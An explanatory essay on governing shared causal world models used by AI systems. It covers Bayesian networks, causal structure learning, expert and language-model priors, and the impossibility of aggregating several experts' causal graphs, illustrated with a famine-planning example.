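# Who should decide the structure of a shared world model that an AI reasons with

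## What a shared world model is, and how editing can make it worse

A shared world model is an explicit description of how some part of the world works that many people share and an AI system uses to draw conclusions. It may be a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them), or a map of the arguments for and against a claim. Its *structure* is the set of variables or concepts it contains and the direct dependencies among them. The AI reasons along those dependencies, so a person who adds, removes or reverses one can change the AI's advice without changing the AI itself. Many editors can contribute knowledge that no single expert has, but they can also make the model worse, through carelessness or on purpose. The people who share the model therefore have to decide who may change its structure, and by what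 procedure.

### Explicit and implicit models

AI researchers also use "world model" in a wider sense. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its environment and anticipate how the environment may change. A large language model can have a world model in this sense. *From Word to World* (2025) tested language models on predicting the next state of a text-based environment. With enough suitable training, the models tracked the environment coherently over long stretches, though their robustness depended on how much behaviour the training covered and how complex the environment was.

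But nobody wrote that model down. It is implicit in the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. In AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks, the pieces are even more scattered. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) locates them in prompts, weights, text databases, tools and controller code, and describes them as hard to inspect and update.

People can try to edit the weights anyway. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 verified facts from Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned four language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to accept altered facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. Afterwards, the models wrongly answered more than a third of the questions they had previously got right about other facts up to five steps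 away in the graph. Confusion between similar names explains little of this, since about 90% of the pairs examined had quite dissimilar names and the answers still flipped about 35% of the time.

Fine-tuning is imprecise, and researchers have developed narrower methods that try to change one fact at a time. These methods have a related difficulty, which *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) illustrates with a person who changes team. Facts that depend on the team should change too, but the person's nationality should stay the same. Someone editing the model's weights has to get both right without a list of which facts depend on which.

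Reading the weights is not much easier. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network in a test collection that researchers at the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried and failed to understand one with 432. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term agenda of fully understanding how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Cammarata is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from a preliminary audit of one modern language model that roughly 90% of its units have one main job (counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately), and proposes as a working hypothesis that networks are far more legible than the field believed. Even if that is right, knowing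 what a neuron responds to would fall well short of being able to delete the dependence of famine on conflict without changing anything else.

In an explicit model that dependence is a single item, which anyone can point to, dispute or delete. Some AI systems already draw on items of this kind. Voice assistants take answers from Wikidata, a database of linked facts that volunteers edit. *Speech World Model* (2025) presents a speech system in which a causal graph of cognitive states, which the system's designers proposed, guides and constrains the reasoning of a language model. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, set out to check AI systems against mathematical models of the world that human experts help to write. (Forecasters on the website Metaculus draw links too, between questions whose answers bear on one another.)

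*Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) proposes a fuller version of the idea. In its imagined example, an AI assistant and a physics teacher edit one causal graph together. The assistant notices that a pupil draws correct diagrams but explains them wrongly in words, and suggests that the problem is linguistic. The teacher can confirm or reject that entry. A separate program checks the graph for consistency and records where each change came from. The proposal is a research agenda, not a finished product, and the difficulties would be much greater with two thousand editors than with the two in this example.

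### Planning for famine

*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) gives a small example. An aid agency planning relief operations asks several experts about the risk of famine in a region. The experts agree that the relevant variables are rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine, and that rainfall is the main influence on yields. They disagree about how conflict leads to famine. One expert thinks it causes famine directly, as poor yields do. Another thinks it acts only by disrupting farming, which reduces yields. A third thinks it does both, because fighting also stops food from reaching people.

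Each opinion corresponds to a *causal graph*. Every direct dependency is a *link*, drawn as an arrow from cause to effect, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Add the probability of each variable given its direct causes (its "parents") and the graph becomes a *Bayesian network*. Those probabilities are its *parameters*. Write R for rainfall, C for conflict, Y for yields and F for famine. For the expert who believes that conflict acts in both ways, the probability of any combination of the four is then

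P(R, C, Y, F) = P(R) × P(C) × P(Y | R, C) × P(F | Y, C)

where the bar means "given". If each variable has just two values, such as good and poor, this formula needs ten numbers: one for rainfall, one for conflict, four for yields and four for famine. A table of all sixteen combinations with no structure behind it would need fifteen. The saving comes from the links that are absent. Leaving out an arrow from rainfall to famine amounts to a claim that, once the agency knows the yields and the state of the conflict, rainfall has nothing to add about famine.

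Besides making predictions, the agency wants to know what would happen if it acted. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation only reveals its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains the difference using the graph. Observing that a region is at peace gives information about the causes of peace as well as its effects. Imposing peace overrides those causes, so the modeller removes every arrow that points into the peace variable and leaves the others in place. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that understanding the consequences of interventions takes assumptions beyond those needed for association. The arrows in a causal graph represent those assumptions.

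An example with only conflict and yields shows how much an arrow matters. Suppose there is conflict in half of all seasons. Yields are poor in 60% of the seasons with conflict and 20% of those without, so the overall probability of poor yields is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Suppose that conflict causes poor yields, because farmers flee their fields. The figures just given can then serve directly as the model's parameters. If instead poor yields cause conflict, because hungry people take up arms, the model needs the probability of conflict given the harvest, which can be calculated from the same records. Conflict and poor yields occur together in 0.3 of all seasons, so the probability of conflict is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 after a poor harvest and 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33, after a good one. The two models give exactly the same probability to every combination of conflict and harvest, so they could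 not be told apart with any number of further records of the same kind.

| Probability | If conflict causes poor yields | If poor yields cause conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Poor yields, if the agency does nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Poor yields, if the agency learns that the season is peaceful | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Poor yields, if a peace deal ends the conflict | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Conflict, if irrigation guarantees good yields | 0.50 | 0.33 |

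The forecasts are the same, but the advice is opposite. If conflict causes poor yields, paying for mediators halves the risk of a bad harvest. If poor yields cause conflict, mediators do nothing for the harvest, and an agency that wants peace should buy irrigation pumps. Bradley and colleagues draw the arrow both ways, from conflict to yields for two of their experts and from yields to conflict in a graph they later use to illustrate a consensus.

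### Numbers, links and variables

An editor can change a model like this in three ways, which differ considerably in how far their consequences spread. The mildest is to change a parameter. If new evidence raises the probability of poor yields during conflict from 0.6 to 0.7, the overall risk rises to 0.45 and the peace deal becomes slightly more valuable. The deal was already worth having, so the agency's plan doesn't change.

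Reversing the link, as the table shows, wipes out the benefit of the peace deal. When a model links one variable to another, its parameters set the strength of the direct effect, which can be zero (an editor who set both probabilities of poor yields to 0.4 would have made conflict irrelevant to the harvest). Without a link, the direct effect is always zero. If an expert draws no arrow from conflict to yields, no choice of numbers can make peace improve the harvest. So people who may adjust only the numbers are limited by the structure somebody else chose.

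Adding a link also requires revising existing probabilities. When yields depend only on rainfall, two probabilities describe them. Adding conflict as a second cause raises the number to four, and the editor cannot simply reuse the original two, because each is an average over seasons with and without conflict.

Changing the variables affects a model even more, because it changes what can be linked. Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, points out that many methods of causal inference give different results about a system's causal relationships depending on which variables the researcher uses. Suppose an editor of the famine model splits "conflict" into "fighting in farmland" and "blocked roads". The old link from conflict to yields now starts from the fighting, and the direct link from conflict to famine now starts from the blocked roads. The model then predicts that a truce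 that only reopens the roads won't improve the harvest, which it couldn't represent while "conflict" was a single variable.

Badly chosen variables can also make one thing appear to cause another when it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways this happens, and both apply to famine planning. First, variables can overlap. If a "food supply index" adds crop yields to imports, and a "trade index" adds imports to exports, the two will tend to move together because both include imports, even if neither affects the other. Second, a variable can be too coarse. Rainfall drives both crop yields and pasture growth. If someone replaces millimetres of rain with a yes-or-no variable for drought, crops and pasture will still be correlated within the drought years, because some droughts are worse than others. An editor who mistakes that remaining correlation for causation will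 add a false link between crops and pasture.

Modellers often pick variables because they can measure them, rather than because they are the right ones. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, writes of a "tyranny of availability", and argues that limits on measurements, data and modelling techniques can be good reasons for a choice. That seems fair for a scientist building one model for one purpose, but in a shared model it means that whoever pays for the surveys has already had a say in the structure.

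### Five ways to make the model worse

*Degradation* here means a decline in a model's coherence, accuracy or usability, in the traceability of its contents, or in its independence from any one faction. A single edit can cause several of these problems at once, but they need different remedies.

Incoherence is the most mechanical of them. The standard case is a loop, which can arise without anyone making a mistake. Bradley and colleagues describe three experts, each with a loop-free graph. Two of them believe that crop yields affect famine, two that famine affects conflict, and two that conflict affects crop yields. If the agency adopts every link that has majority support, it gets a loop from crop yields to famine to conflict and back. The formula for a Bayesian network then no longer works, because it requires an order in which every cause comes before its effects.

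Even a loop of two variables can contain probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose one editor keeps the link from conflict to yields, with the probabilities above, 0.6 and 0.2. Another adds the reverse link and sets the probability of conflict at 0.9 after poor yields and 0.5 after good ones. The 0.5 means that good yields occur equally often in conflict and in peace. Combined with 0.6 and 0.2, it implies that the probability of conflict given poor yields is 6/7, or about 0.86, rather than 0.9. Each editor's numbers are possible on their own, but no joint probability distribution fits both sets.

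A model can be coherent and still be false. If an editor removes the link from conflict to famine because they believe relief convoys always get through, no consistency check will detect the mistake. A model with a false structure can also make good forecasts for a long time. If the arrow between conflict and yields points the wrong way, the model will still give poor harvests a probability of 0.4 each year and be right about how often they come, so the error will only show up when somebody acts on it.

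A model can become bloated even when every edit is reasonable. An editor who adds food prices, then export bans, then locusts as causes of famine may have good grounds every time. But each new yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities the model needs for famine, from four with two causes to 1,024 with ten. An agency with forty years of records cannot estimate that many unless it assumes some simpler rule for how the causes combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal test for part of the problem, the *minimality condition*. A graph fails it if someone could delete a link and the probabilities would still show every independence that the smaller graph implies. Such a link makes no difference to its effect once the other causes are taken into account. The test does not help with a thousand links that each make a tiny difference, or with editors who add "harvest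 size" as a new variable because they did not notice "crop yields".

Editing can also erase *provenance*, the record of who added an element, when, and on what evidence. Suppose the figure of 0.6 came from a survey of one district during one war. Somebody merges two variables, and the note about the survey disappears. The model's output doesn't change that day. Years later the researchers withdraw the survey, and nobody can tell which parameters rested on it, or whether two links that seemed to support each other both came from the same report.

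Finally, capture is control of the model by a faction, and it can happen without anyone making a false statement or breaking a rule. The three experts whose majorities form a circle provide an example. The agency could avoid the loop by voting on the links one at a time and rejecting any link that would close a circle with those already accepted. Bradley and colleagues observe that the order of the votes can then decide the outcome, and that whoever sets the agenda can exploit this. A chair who doesn't want the war to count as a cause of famine could put the link from conflict to yields last. The links from yields to famine and from famine to conflict would both pass, and the link from conflict to yields would be rejected despite having the same two-to-one support. In the resulting graph, peace has no effect on famine. If the chair instead put the link from famine to conflict last, the graph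 would run from conflict to yields to famine, and the model would treat a peace deal as a way to relieve famine.

An editing procedure is hard to design because fixing one kind of degradation often causes another. The natural way to remove a loop is to give each variable a date. This year's poor harvest leads to next year's conflict, which damages next year's harvest, so there is no loop. This is probably more accurate too. But three variables over ten years become thirty, and an editor who merges the years to simplify the model will bring the loop back.

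Strict sourcing rules can also make the model less accurate. If the agency deletes every link without a citation, it may lose the one from conflict to famine, which nobody documented because all the staff take it for granted. An AI that reasons from the graph treats a missing link as meaning that there is no direct effect, so the deletion introduces a falsehood. Appointing a panel of experts to keep false links out carries a different risk, because a faction would want to take over the panel.

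## How much of the structure data can settle

A procedure for editing links is needed because data may not settle all of them. The aid agency has records of rainfall, conflict, harvests and famine, and algorithms can infer a causal graph from such records, a task called *structure learning* or causal discovery. Relying on these algorithms assumes that somebody has already chosen the right variables, that there are enough records, and that the algorithm finds the true graph. Any of these assumptions can fail, and even when they all hold, the data may leave some links unsettled.

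### Chains, forks and colliders

Structure learning relies on *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if someone who knows the third can learn nothing about one of them from the other. If famine follows half of all poor harvests and a tenth of good ones, regardless of conflict, then under the earlier figures for conflict and harvests, famine is more common in seasons of conflict (34%) than in peaceful ones (18%). Among seasons with poor harvests, though, famine follows half the time with or without conflict. So conflict and famine are dependent overall, but independent given the harvest.

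Consider three graphs over these variables:

| Graph | Name | Conflict and famine over all seasons | Conflict and famine among seasons with equal harvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| conflict → yields → famine | Chain | Dependent | Independent |
| conflict ← yields → famine | Fork | Dependent | Independent |
| conflict → yields ← famine | Collider | Independent | Dependent |

The collider would be right if war and hunger each ruined harvests (starving farmers cannot plough) and had nothing else to do with each other. Among seasons with poor harvests they would then be related, since a harvest that failed without a famine probably failed because of a war. The agency's records show the opposite pattern, which rules the collider out. They cannot decide between the chain and the fork, because

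P(C) × P(Y | C) × P(F | Y) = P(Y) × P(C | Y) × P(F | Y)

The first two factors on each side multiply to the joint probability of conflict and yields. The advice still depends on the direction of the arrow, because a peace deal cuts the risk of famine from 26% to 18% if the chain is right but doesn't change it if the fork is right.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent* and form an equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no link between them. In *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman and Geiger (1995) explicitly assume that data cannot help to discriminate between such graphs. According to *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020), the chain and the fork are the same hypothesis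 if arrows only record independences, but if arrows mean causes, they are different hypotheses that observation still can't separate.

### Learning a graph from records

How much the data leave open depends on the rest of the graph, as the PC algorithm shows. PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the best-known *constraint-based* method. It uses tests of independence to delete links and then to direct those that remain. Suppose that conflict acts both directly and through harvests, as one of the experts thinks, and that every test gives the correct result. PC then works as follows.

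1. It draws a link without a direction between every pair of variables, six in all.
2. It deletes the link between any two variables that are independent. Rainfall and conflict are, so their link goes.
3. It repeats the tests among seasons that agree on one other variable, and then on two. Rainfall and famine turn out to be independent among seasons that agree on both harvest and conflict, so their link goes too.
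4. It looks for colliders. Rainfall and conflict both have links to yields but not to each other, and they were independent without any need to hold yields fixed. Only a collider produces that pattern, so both arrows point into yields.
5. It directs the remaining links so as to create no new collider and no loop. An arrow from famine to yields would make another collider with rainfall, so the arrow runs from yields to famine. An arrow from famine to conflict would then close a loop, so that one runs from conflict to famine.

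PC gets all four arrows right, including the one between conflict and yields, which it could never direct from records of those two variables alone. This result depends on the agency's decision to record rainfall. Without the rainfall records, every pair of the remaining three variables would have a link, and PC could not direct any of them, because all six loop-free ways of drawing the arrows are equivalent.

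PC also needs assumptions about the world. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard ones, including that there are no loops and no hidden common causes. If drought reduces both crops and milk, and nobody recorded drought, PC will link crops to milk. Another assumption, *faithfulness*, is that no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel. If conflict attracted exactly enough food aid to replace the food it kept out, conflict and famine would look unrelated, and PC would delete a real link.

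The number of records also limits what the data can settle. With forty seasons, the test in step 3 that deletes the link between rainfall and famine compares seasons within four groups that average ten seasons each. Some tests will give wrong results, and each wrong deletion changes which tests PC runs next.

*Score-based* methods instead give every candidate graph a score and search for the highest. A common score is the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC. In the notation of Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021), in *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning*, its ordinary form is

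BIC = LL(G | D) − (log₂ N / 2) × p

LL is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable graph G makes the data D with its best-fitting parameters. N is the number of records and p the number of free parameters, so the second term penalises complexity. Suppose the search tries adding conflict as a cause of yields alongside rainfall, which raises the number of parameters for yields from two to four. With forty records, the penalty rises by log₂ 40, or about 5.3, and the search adds the link only if it makes the records more than 40 times as probable as before. With 4,000 records, the link must make them more than 4,000 times as probable, but a link that reflects a real effect will easily do so, because its advantage grows with every record.

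The simplest search, *hill-climbing*, starts from a graph with no links. It tries every addition, removal and reversal of a single link, makes the change that raises the score most, and repeats until no change raises it. It can therefore stop at one graph when a quite different graph would score higher. Ten variables allow more than four billion billion loop-free graphs, too many to check one by one. Hidden common causes mislead this method too, and it can't tell equivalent graphs apart. The chain and the fork get identical scores because they fit equally well and have five parameters each.

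Algorithms that infer causal structure from data often perform poorly on realistic graphs. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested several on simulated data for four causal systems from recent scientific studies. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the true links and proposes few false ones. The PC algorithm scored 0.57 on an 11-variable graph of bus delays and 0.04 on a 63-variable graph of COVID-19 complications. Real data are even harder to learn from, because they have gaps and errors and leave out causes. Constantinou and colleagues observe that algorithms make mistakes no person would, such as concluding that a dancer's moves influence the music.

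### Adding what people know

People can supply some of what the records lack. The most direct way is to require or forbid particular links, so that the algorithm considers only graphs that comply. When Srivastava and colleagues forbade links that experts on the bus system had ruled out, the share of proposed links that were correct rose from 64% to 70%, and no true links were lost.

Agreement on the order of events is often easier to get, because people who disagree about causes can still agree about dates. If this year's fighting began in the spring, this autumn's harvest did not cause it, which rules out the fork. Constantinou and colleagues found that forbidding arrows from later variables to earlier ones can fail when some variables have no date. Suppose planting comes before harvest and food prices have no date. A graph in which harvest affects prices and prices affect planting has no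 forbidden arrow, but it still makes the harvest a cause of the planting that preceded it. Their software therefore also forbids indirect routes from later variables to earlier ones.

A gentler way is to give each graph a probability before looking at the data. Bayes' rule then combines that *prior* with the evidence:

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G)

Nobody can specify a prior for billions of graphs by hand. In *Learning Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013) let a user express most of what they know as one best-guess network, and their method derives the rest of the prior from it.

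Enough data will correct a bad prior when the graphs are in different equivalence classes. But within a class, P(D | G) is the same for every graph, so the data can't change their relative probabilities, and whoever sets the prior decides which graph is favored. An editor who thinks the chain is three times as likely as the fork will still think so after a million records, and so will an AI that uses the editor's prior.

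Constantinou and colleagues tested many kinds of knowledge-based constraints on six published networks, with between 100 and a million simulated records. Overall, knowledge mattered less as the amount of data grew, although some kinds mattered more. But they took the constraints from the true graph, so the simulated expert knowledge was always correct.

### When the expert is wrong

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning*, studied the effect of experts being wrong. They generated random graphs with 20 variables and 20 links, simulated data from them, and forced the learned graph to contain between one and six false links. They then counted the missing, extra and reversed links. Without expert input, the learned graphs averaged 10.0 errors.

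| What the expert got wrong | Errors with one false link | Errors with six |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed a direct link | 13.7 | 27.9 |
| Reversed an indirect influence | 13.9 | 22.7 |
| Linked two unrelated variables | 12.4 | 18.7 |
| Called an indirect influence direct | 10.5 | 12.9 |

Six backward arrows add almost 18 errors, about three each. The famine example shows how one backward arrow leads to other errors. Suppose that rainfall and conflict each affect yields, but an expert insists that yields affect conflict. The graph now implies that rainfall and conflict are unrelated among seasons with equal harvests. In the records they are related, since a poor harvest in a wet year suggests there was conflict. If the algorithm must keep the expert's arrow, it can fit the records only by adding a false link between rainfall and conflict. Mistaking an indirect influence for a direct one does much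 less harm because it still gets the order of causes right.

The number of correct links needed to make up for a wrong one varies too much to give a general rule about how reliable an editor must be. On Alarm, a published network of 37 variables about monitoring patients, the PC algorithm needed 8.4 correct links on average to recover from one wrong link, and hill-climbing needed 4.1. On a network about car insurance, hill-climbing needed only 0.6. It misses so many links there on its own that even a backward arrow helps, because it shows where a link belongs.

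Chen and colleagues also propose a way to catch backward arrows. These tend to produce triangles, in which one variable affects another both directly and through a third, so the algorithm flags any expert link that ends up in a triangle. It then reverses the link and tries again, and if the reversed link is also flagged, it drops both. By their summary, this catches about 60% of false links but also loses about 15% of correct ones. The links at risk include correct ones in theories that contain triangles, such as a theory that conflict causes famine both directly and through the harvest.

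Hiremath and colleagues let the expert choose only the order of the tests. Their algorithm first tests the links that the expert believes are false. If it deletes those early, it runs fewer tests on the true links and has fewer chances to delete one by accident. Under PC's usual assumptions, the method still reaches the right answer with unlimited data, however bad the expert is. With limited data, an expert who does better than chance provably helps, provided that the expert's mistakes are independent.

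They tried it on 100 records from the Sachs dataset, which measures 11 proteins in human immune cells. As simulated experts became more accurate, the F1 score of the better of two versions rose by over 30 points. In further experiments, experts worse than chance reduced performance by about 8%. Letting only test results decide limits the harm from bad experts, but it also means an expert can't settle the direction of a link when the data can't determine it, which is where the agency needs an expert most.

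*Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) lets an expert settle questions about structure, but treats the expert's answers as fallible. The method keeps a weighted collection of candidate graphs. It asks the expert about one pair of variables at a time, and the expert chooses between an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no direct link. Graphs that agree with the answer gain weight. To save the expert's time, the method asks about pairs for which the candidates make confident but contradictory predictions.

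Suppose the chain and the fork start out equally likely, and that in ten answers about the arrow between conflict and yields, the expert gets it right eight times, reverses it once and says once that there is no arrow. One answer in favour of the chain raises its probability to 8/9, or about 89%. A second, independent answer in its favour raises it to 64/65, or over 98%.

On the Sachs data, forty answers removed about 14 errors from the graph. This is limited evidence, because the answers were simulated from the reference graph and 11 proteins make only 55 pairs. The method also did at least as well as simpler ways of choosing questions when the simulated experts were noisier than it assumed or favoured one direction. But it is guaranteed to converge on the truth only if it can ask about each doubtful pair without limit, and a person who is asked the same question twice will usually give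 the same answer. To reach 98%, the agency would need another expert whose mistakes are independent of the first one's.

Real experts also vary a great deal. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked 20 people about pairs of variables in Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease, without showing them the graph. Some participants were sure of nearly everything, while others' confidence varied from question to question. Some methods let a user state how accurate each expert is (*A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*, 2021), but somebody has to know that. Lin and colleagues also include the bad actor, who misleads on purpose, in their list of types. Bonilla and colleagues explicitly assume that there are none. That assumption might be reasonable for a closed panel, but probably not for a model that anyone can edit.

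### Links proposed by language models

Language models can answer thousands of such questions in an hour, so researchers have tried using them as experts. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether one variable directly causes another, for the pairs in six published graphs. The test used five styles of prompt and about 2.5 million questions in all. The models proposed far too many links. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the links they proposed were in the published version.

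The models accepted 40% of the pairs in which the influence was only indirect and 36% of those with the arrow backwards, compared with 28% of other false links. So they were better at detecting that two things are related than at identifying how. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the indirect links would do little damage, but the backward ones would do a lot. In more than four-fifths of both kinds of mistake, the model reported confidence of 80% or higher. Agreement between prompts or between models was on average a better guide to accuracy than reported confidence, though the difference was not statistically significant. These were freely downloadable models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the best of late 2026, so a current leading model would probably make fewer errors. But the larger models in the study also proposed too many links on every graph, so size alone didn't solve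 the problem.

Some earlier results looked much better, partly because the answers were in the models' training data. Srivastava and colleagues checked this by giving models such as GPT-4 only the name of a well-known network and asking for its variables. The answers for Alarm were perfect, which causal reasoning could not explain. When the prompt gave Asia's variables, the answers also reproduced all its links, though this is weaker evidence of memorization because common sense connects smoking with lung cancer. On the same tests, the answers for the four newer graphs scored zero.

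Later checks suggest that the problem is concentrated in a few famous examples. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, recited the Asia network almost perfectly but knew little or nothing of four others, including Alarm. Kumar and colleagues found signs of familiarity in five of 72 combinations of model and graph, all five involving a version of Asia. *DMCD* (2026), whose method drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables, found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) reports its scores on the Sachs network separately because the model it tested was more likely to have seen that network in training. Hiremath and colleagues also used Sachs data, which casts some doubt on their finding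 that guesses from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 improved their algorithm's performance by 15%.

On the newer graphs, language models are still useful, particularly in combination with data. Srivastava and colleagues took the graph that a language model proposed, and forbade PC to delete any of its links. The F1 scores were:

| Graph | Variables | PC alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
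| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The combination performs best every time, although all three are close to useless on the largest graph. It also gives up the protection that Hiremath and colleagues insist on, because a false link from the language model stays in no matter how much data arrives. Forbidding the links that the model did not propose made the results worse, so the lack of a proposal is a poor reason to delete a link.

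These scores also all measure agreement with human judgment, so they can't show that data could replace it. The "true" graph for Alzheimer's disease contains the links that at least two of five experts agreed on, and the five disagreed substantially. A score of 0.66 measures how closely an algorithm's graph matches the result of that vote. If the panel was wrong about a link, an algorithm that gets it right receives a lower score.

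### Questions for data, for experiments and for people

Data can help the aid agency choose among the graphs its three experts drew for conflict and famine, because the graphs belong to different equivalence classes. If conflict causes famine only directly, harvests should be no worse in wartime. If it acts only through the harvest, famine should be no more common in wartime among seasons with equal harvests. If the records contradict both predictions, conflict acts in both ways. With enough seasons and no hidden common cause, the records can settle the question without a vote. Forty seasons may well be too few, in which case the agency should look for records from neighbouring regions before it appoints someone to decide.

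When the remaining graphs are equivalent, an experiment can often distinguish them. Suppose the agency has enough irrigation pumps for half the districts and allocates them by lottery. Famine should fall in the districts that receive pumps whether the chain or the fork is right, but conflict should fall there only if the fork is right, because harvests affect conflict only in the fork. The agency can't randomize conflict in the same way, and for many variables in a shared model an experiment would be impossible, unethical or too late.

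People have to answer the questions that data can't settle. They must choose the variables and how finely to divide them, which is partly a question of values. They must also say whether something important is missing from the records, whether an old survey still describes a district after a war, and which way a causal arrow runs when no experiment is possible. An algorithm that takes their answers as fixed will build on them even if they are wrong.

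## Combining many people's causal graphs by voting or averaging

People often disagree about the questions that data leave open. The simplest way to combine their answers is to vote on every link in the graph. Another is to average their probabilities and draw whatever graph fits the result. Both methods can go wrong even if everyone is competent and honest.

### A majority for every link

The three experts whose majorities form a loop all think that rainfall affects yields. Call them Ada, Ben and Cleo. They vote on the other links as follows:

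| | yields → famine | famine → conflict | conflict → yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Majority voting on each link can produce a loop even when no expert's graph contains one. Each expert leaves out one of the loop's three links, but they leave out different ones, so all three links win a majority. This needs at least three variables. With two, no expert draws arrows in both directions, so the two directions can't both have a majority.

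Perhaps some other rule would do better. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule for turning the experts' graphs into one graph meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of loop-free graphs that the experts might submit.
- The resulting graph never contains a loop.
- The rule is unbiased. Its verdict on a link depends only on what the experts think about that link, and it treats "yes" and "no" alike, so if every expert changed sides, the verdict would change too.
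- No single expert determines the result whatever the others think.

This follows from a general theorem about voting on logically connected claims, in the same family as Kenneth Arrow's theorem about ranking options. The table alone shows why it holds. To avoid the loop, a rule must reject at least one of the three links. Suppose it rejects the link from conflict to yields. Ben and Cleo wanted that link, so Ada has overruled them both. Since the rule is unbiased, she would also have got her way if she had been the only one in favour. Rejecting a different link would give the same power to Ben or Cleo.

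So far Ada has this power over only one link, but the ban on loops extends it. If she alone draws an arrow from conflict to yields and the other two draw the reverse, the rule accepts her arrow and so must reject theirs. Similar steps show that she decides every link, however the votes are divided. In a larger panel, if two groups can each get a link accepted, the people who belong to both can get one accepted without the others. Repeating this argument reduces the group that can do this to one person.

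### Ways out, and what they cost

A workable procedure has to give up one of the four conditions. Allowing loops would leave the model without a consistent set of probabilities, so the procedure has to drop one of the other three.

The easiest option, where it is available, is to restrict the graphs that experts may submit. If the experts agree on when things happen and draw arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, the combined arrows cannot form a loop. The agency can then use any threshold, even accepting every link that has at least one supporter. However, every variable needs a date, which makes the model larger, and the experts have to agree on the dates.

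Majority voting is also safe if the experts can stand in a line so that the supporters of each link are all on one side and its opponents on the other. The majority's graph is then the graph of the person in the middle. The agency's original panel can line up this way. In the middle is the expert who thinks that conflict causes famine both directly and through farming, so the majority adopts that expert's graph. Ada, Ben and Cleo can't form such a line, because each is the only opponent of some link and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion before the vote might make such a line possible, but this isn't guaranteed.

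Another option is to require more than a simple majority. In a model with *m* variables, a threshold guarantees that there are no loops only if each link needs support from more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the experts. Every expert leaves out at least one link of any possible loop. In a loop of *m* links, the average link therefore has at most (*m* − 1)/*m* of the votes, so the links can't all have more than that. A lower threshold is enough to rule out shorter loops. With four variables, a link needs support from 8 experts out of 10. With 20 variables, it needs 96 out of 100, and with 100 variables, it needs all 100.

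A threshold this high lets a small minority delete almost any link. Ada, Ben and Cleo would keep only the link from rainfall to yields, and an AI that used their graph would conclude that harvests, conflict and famine are unrelated, which all three experts deny. Even a simple majority rule can delete something that everyone believes. Bradley and colleagues describe experts who agree that one variable affects another but disagree about the route. Suppose a third of the agency's experts think conflict causes famine by driving farmers away, a third by closing roads and a third by frightening off donors. No link on any route gets more than a third of the votes, so the combined graph shows no effect of conflict on famine.

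A lower threshold discards fewer links, but any loops must then be removed another way. In *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each graph a weight, keep the links that appear in graphs with, say, half the total weight, and then delete the weakest links until no loop remains. Their graphs come from nine structure-learning algorithms rather than from people, and they weight each graph by how well it predicts records that weren't used to build it.

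In tests on simulated data with 100 variables and 250 records, the combined graph had about one error on average when the true graph was a chain, compared with ten for an older method that combines graphs learned from resampled data. When one variable caused all the others, it had about two errors, compared with 32. But for two of the three kinds of graph, a single algorithm received more than 97% of the weight, so the method did little combining. The simulations also gave every variable noise of the same strength, an assumption under which data can reveal the direction of every arrow. Weights of this kind can't distinguish between equivalent graphs that predict the records equally well.

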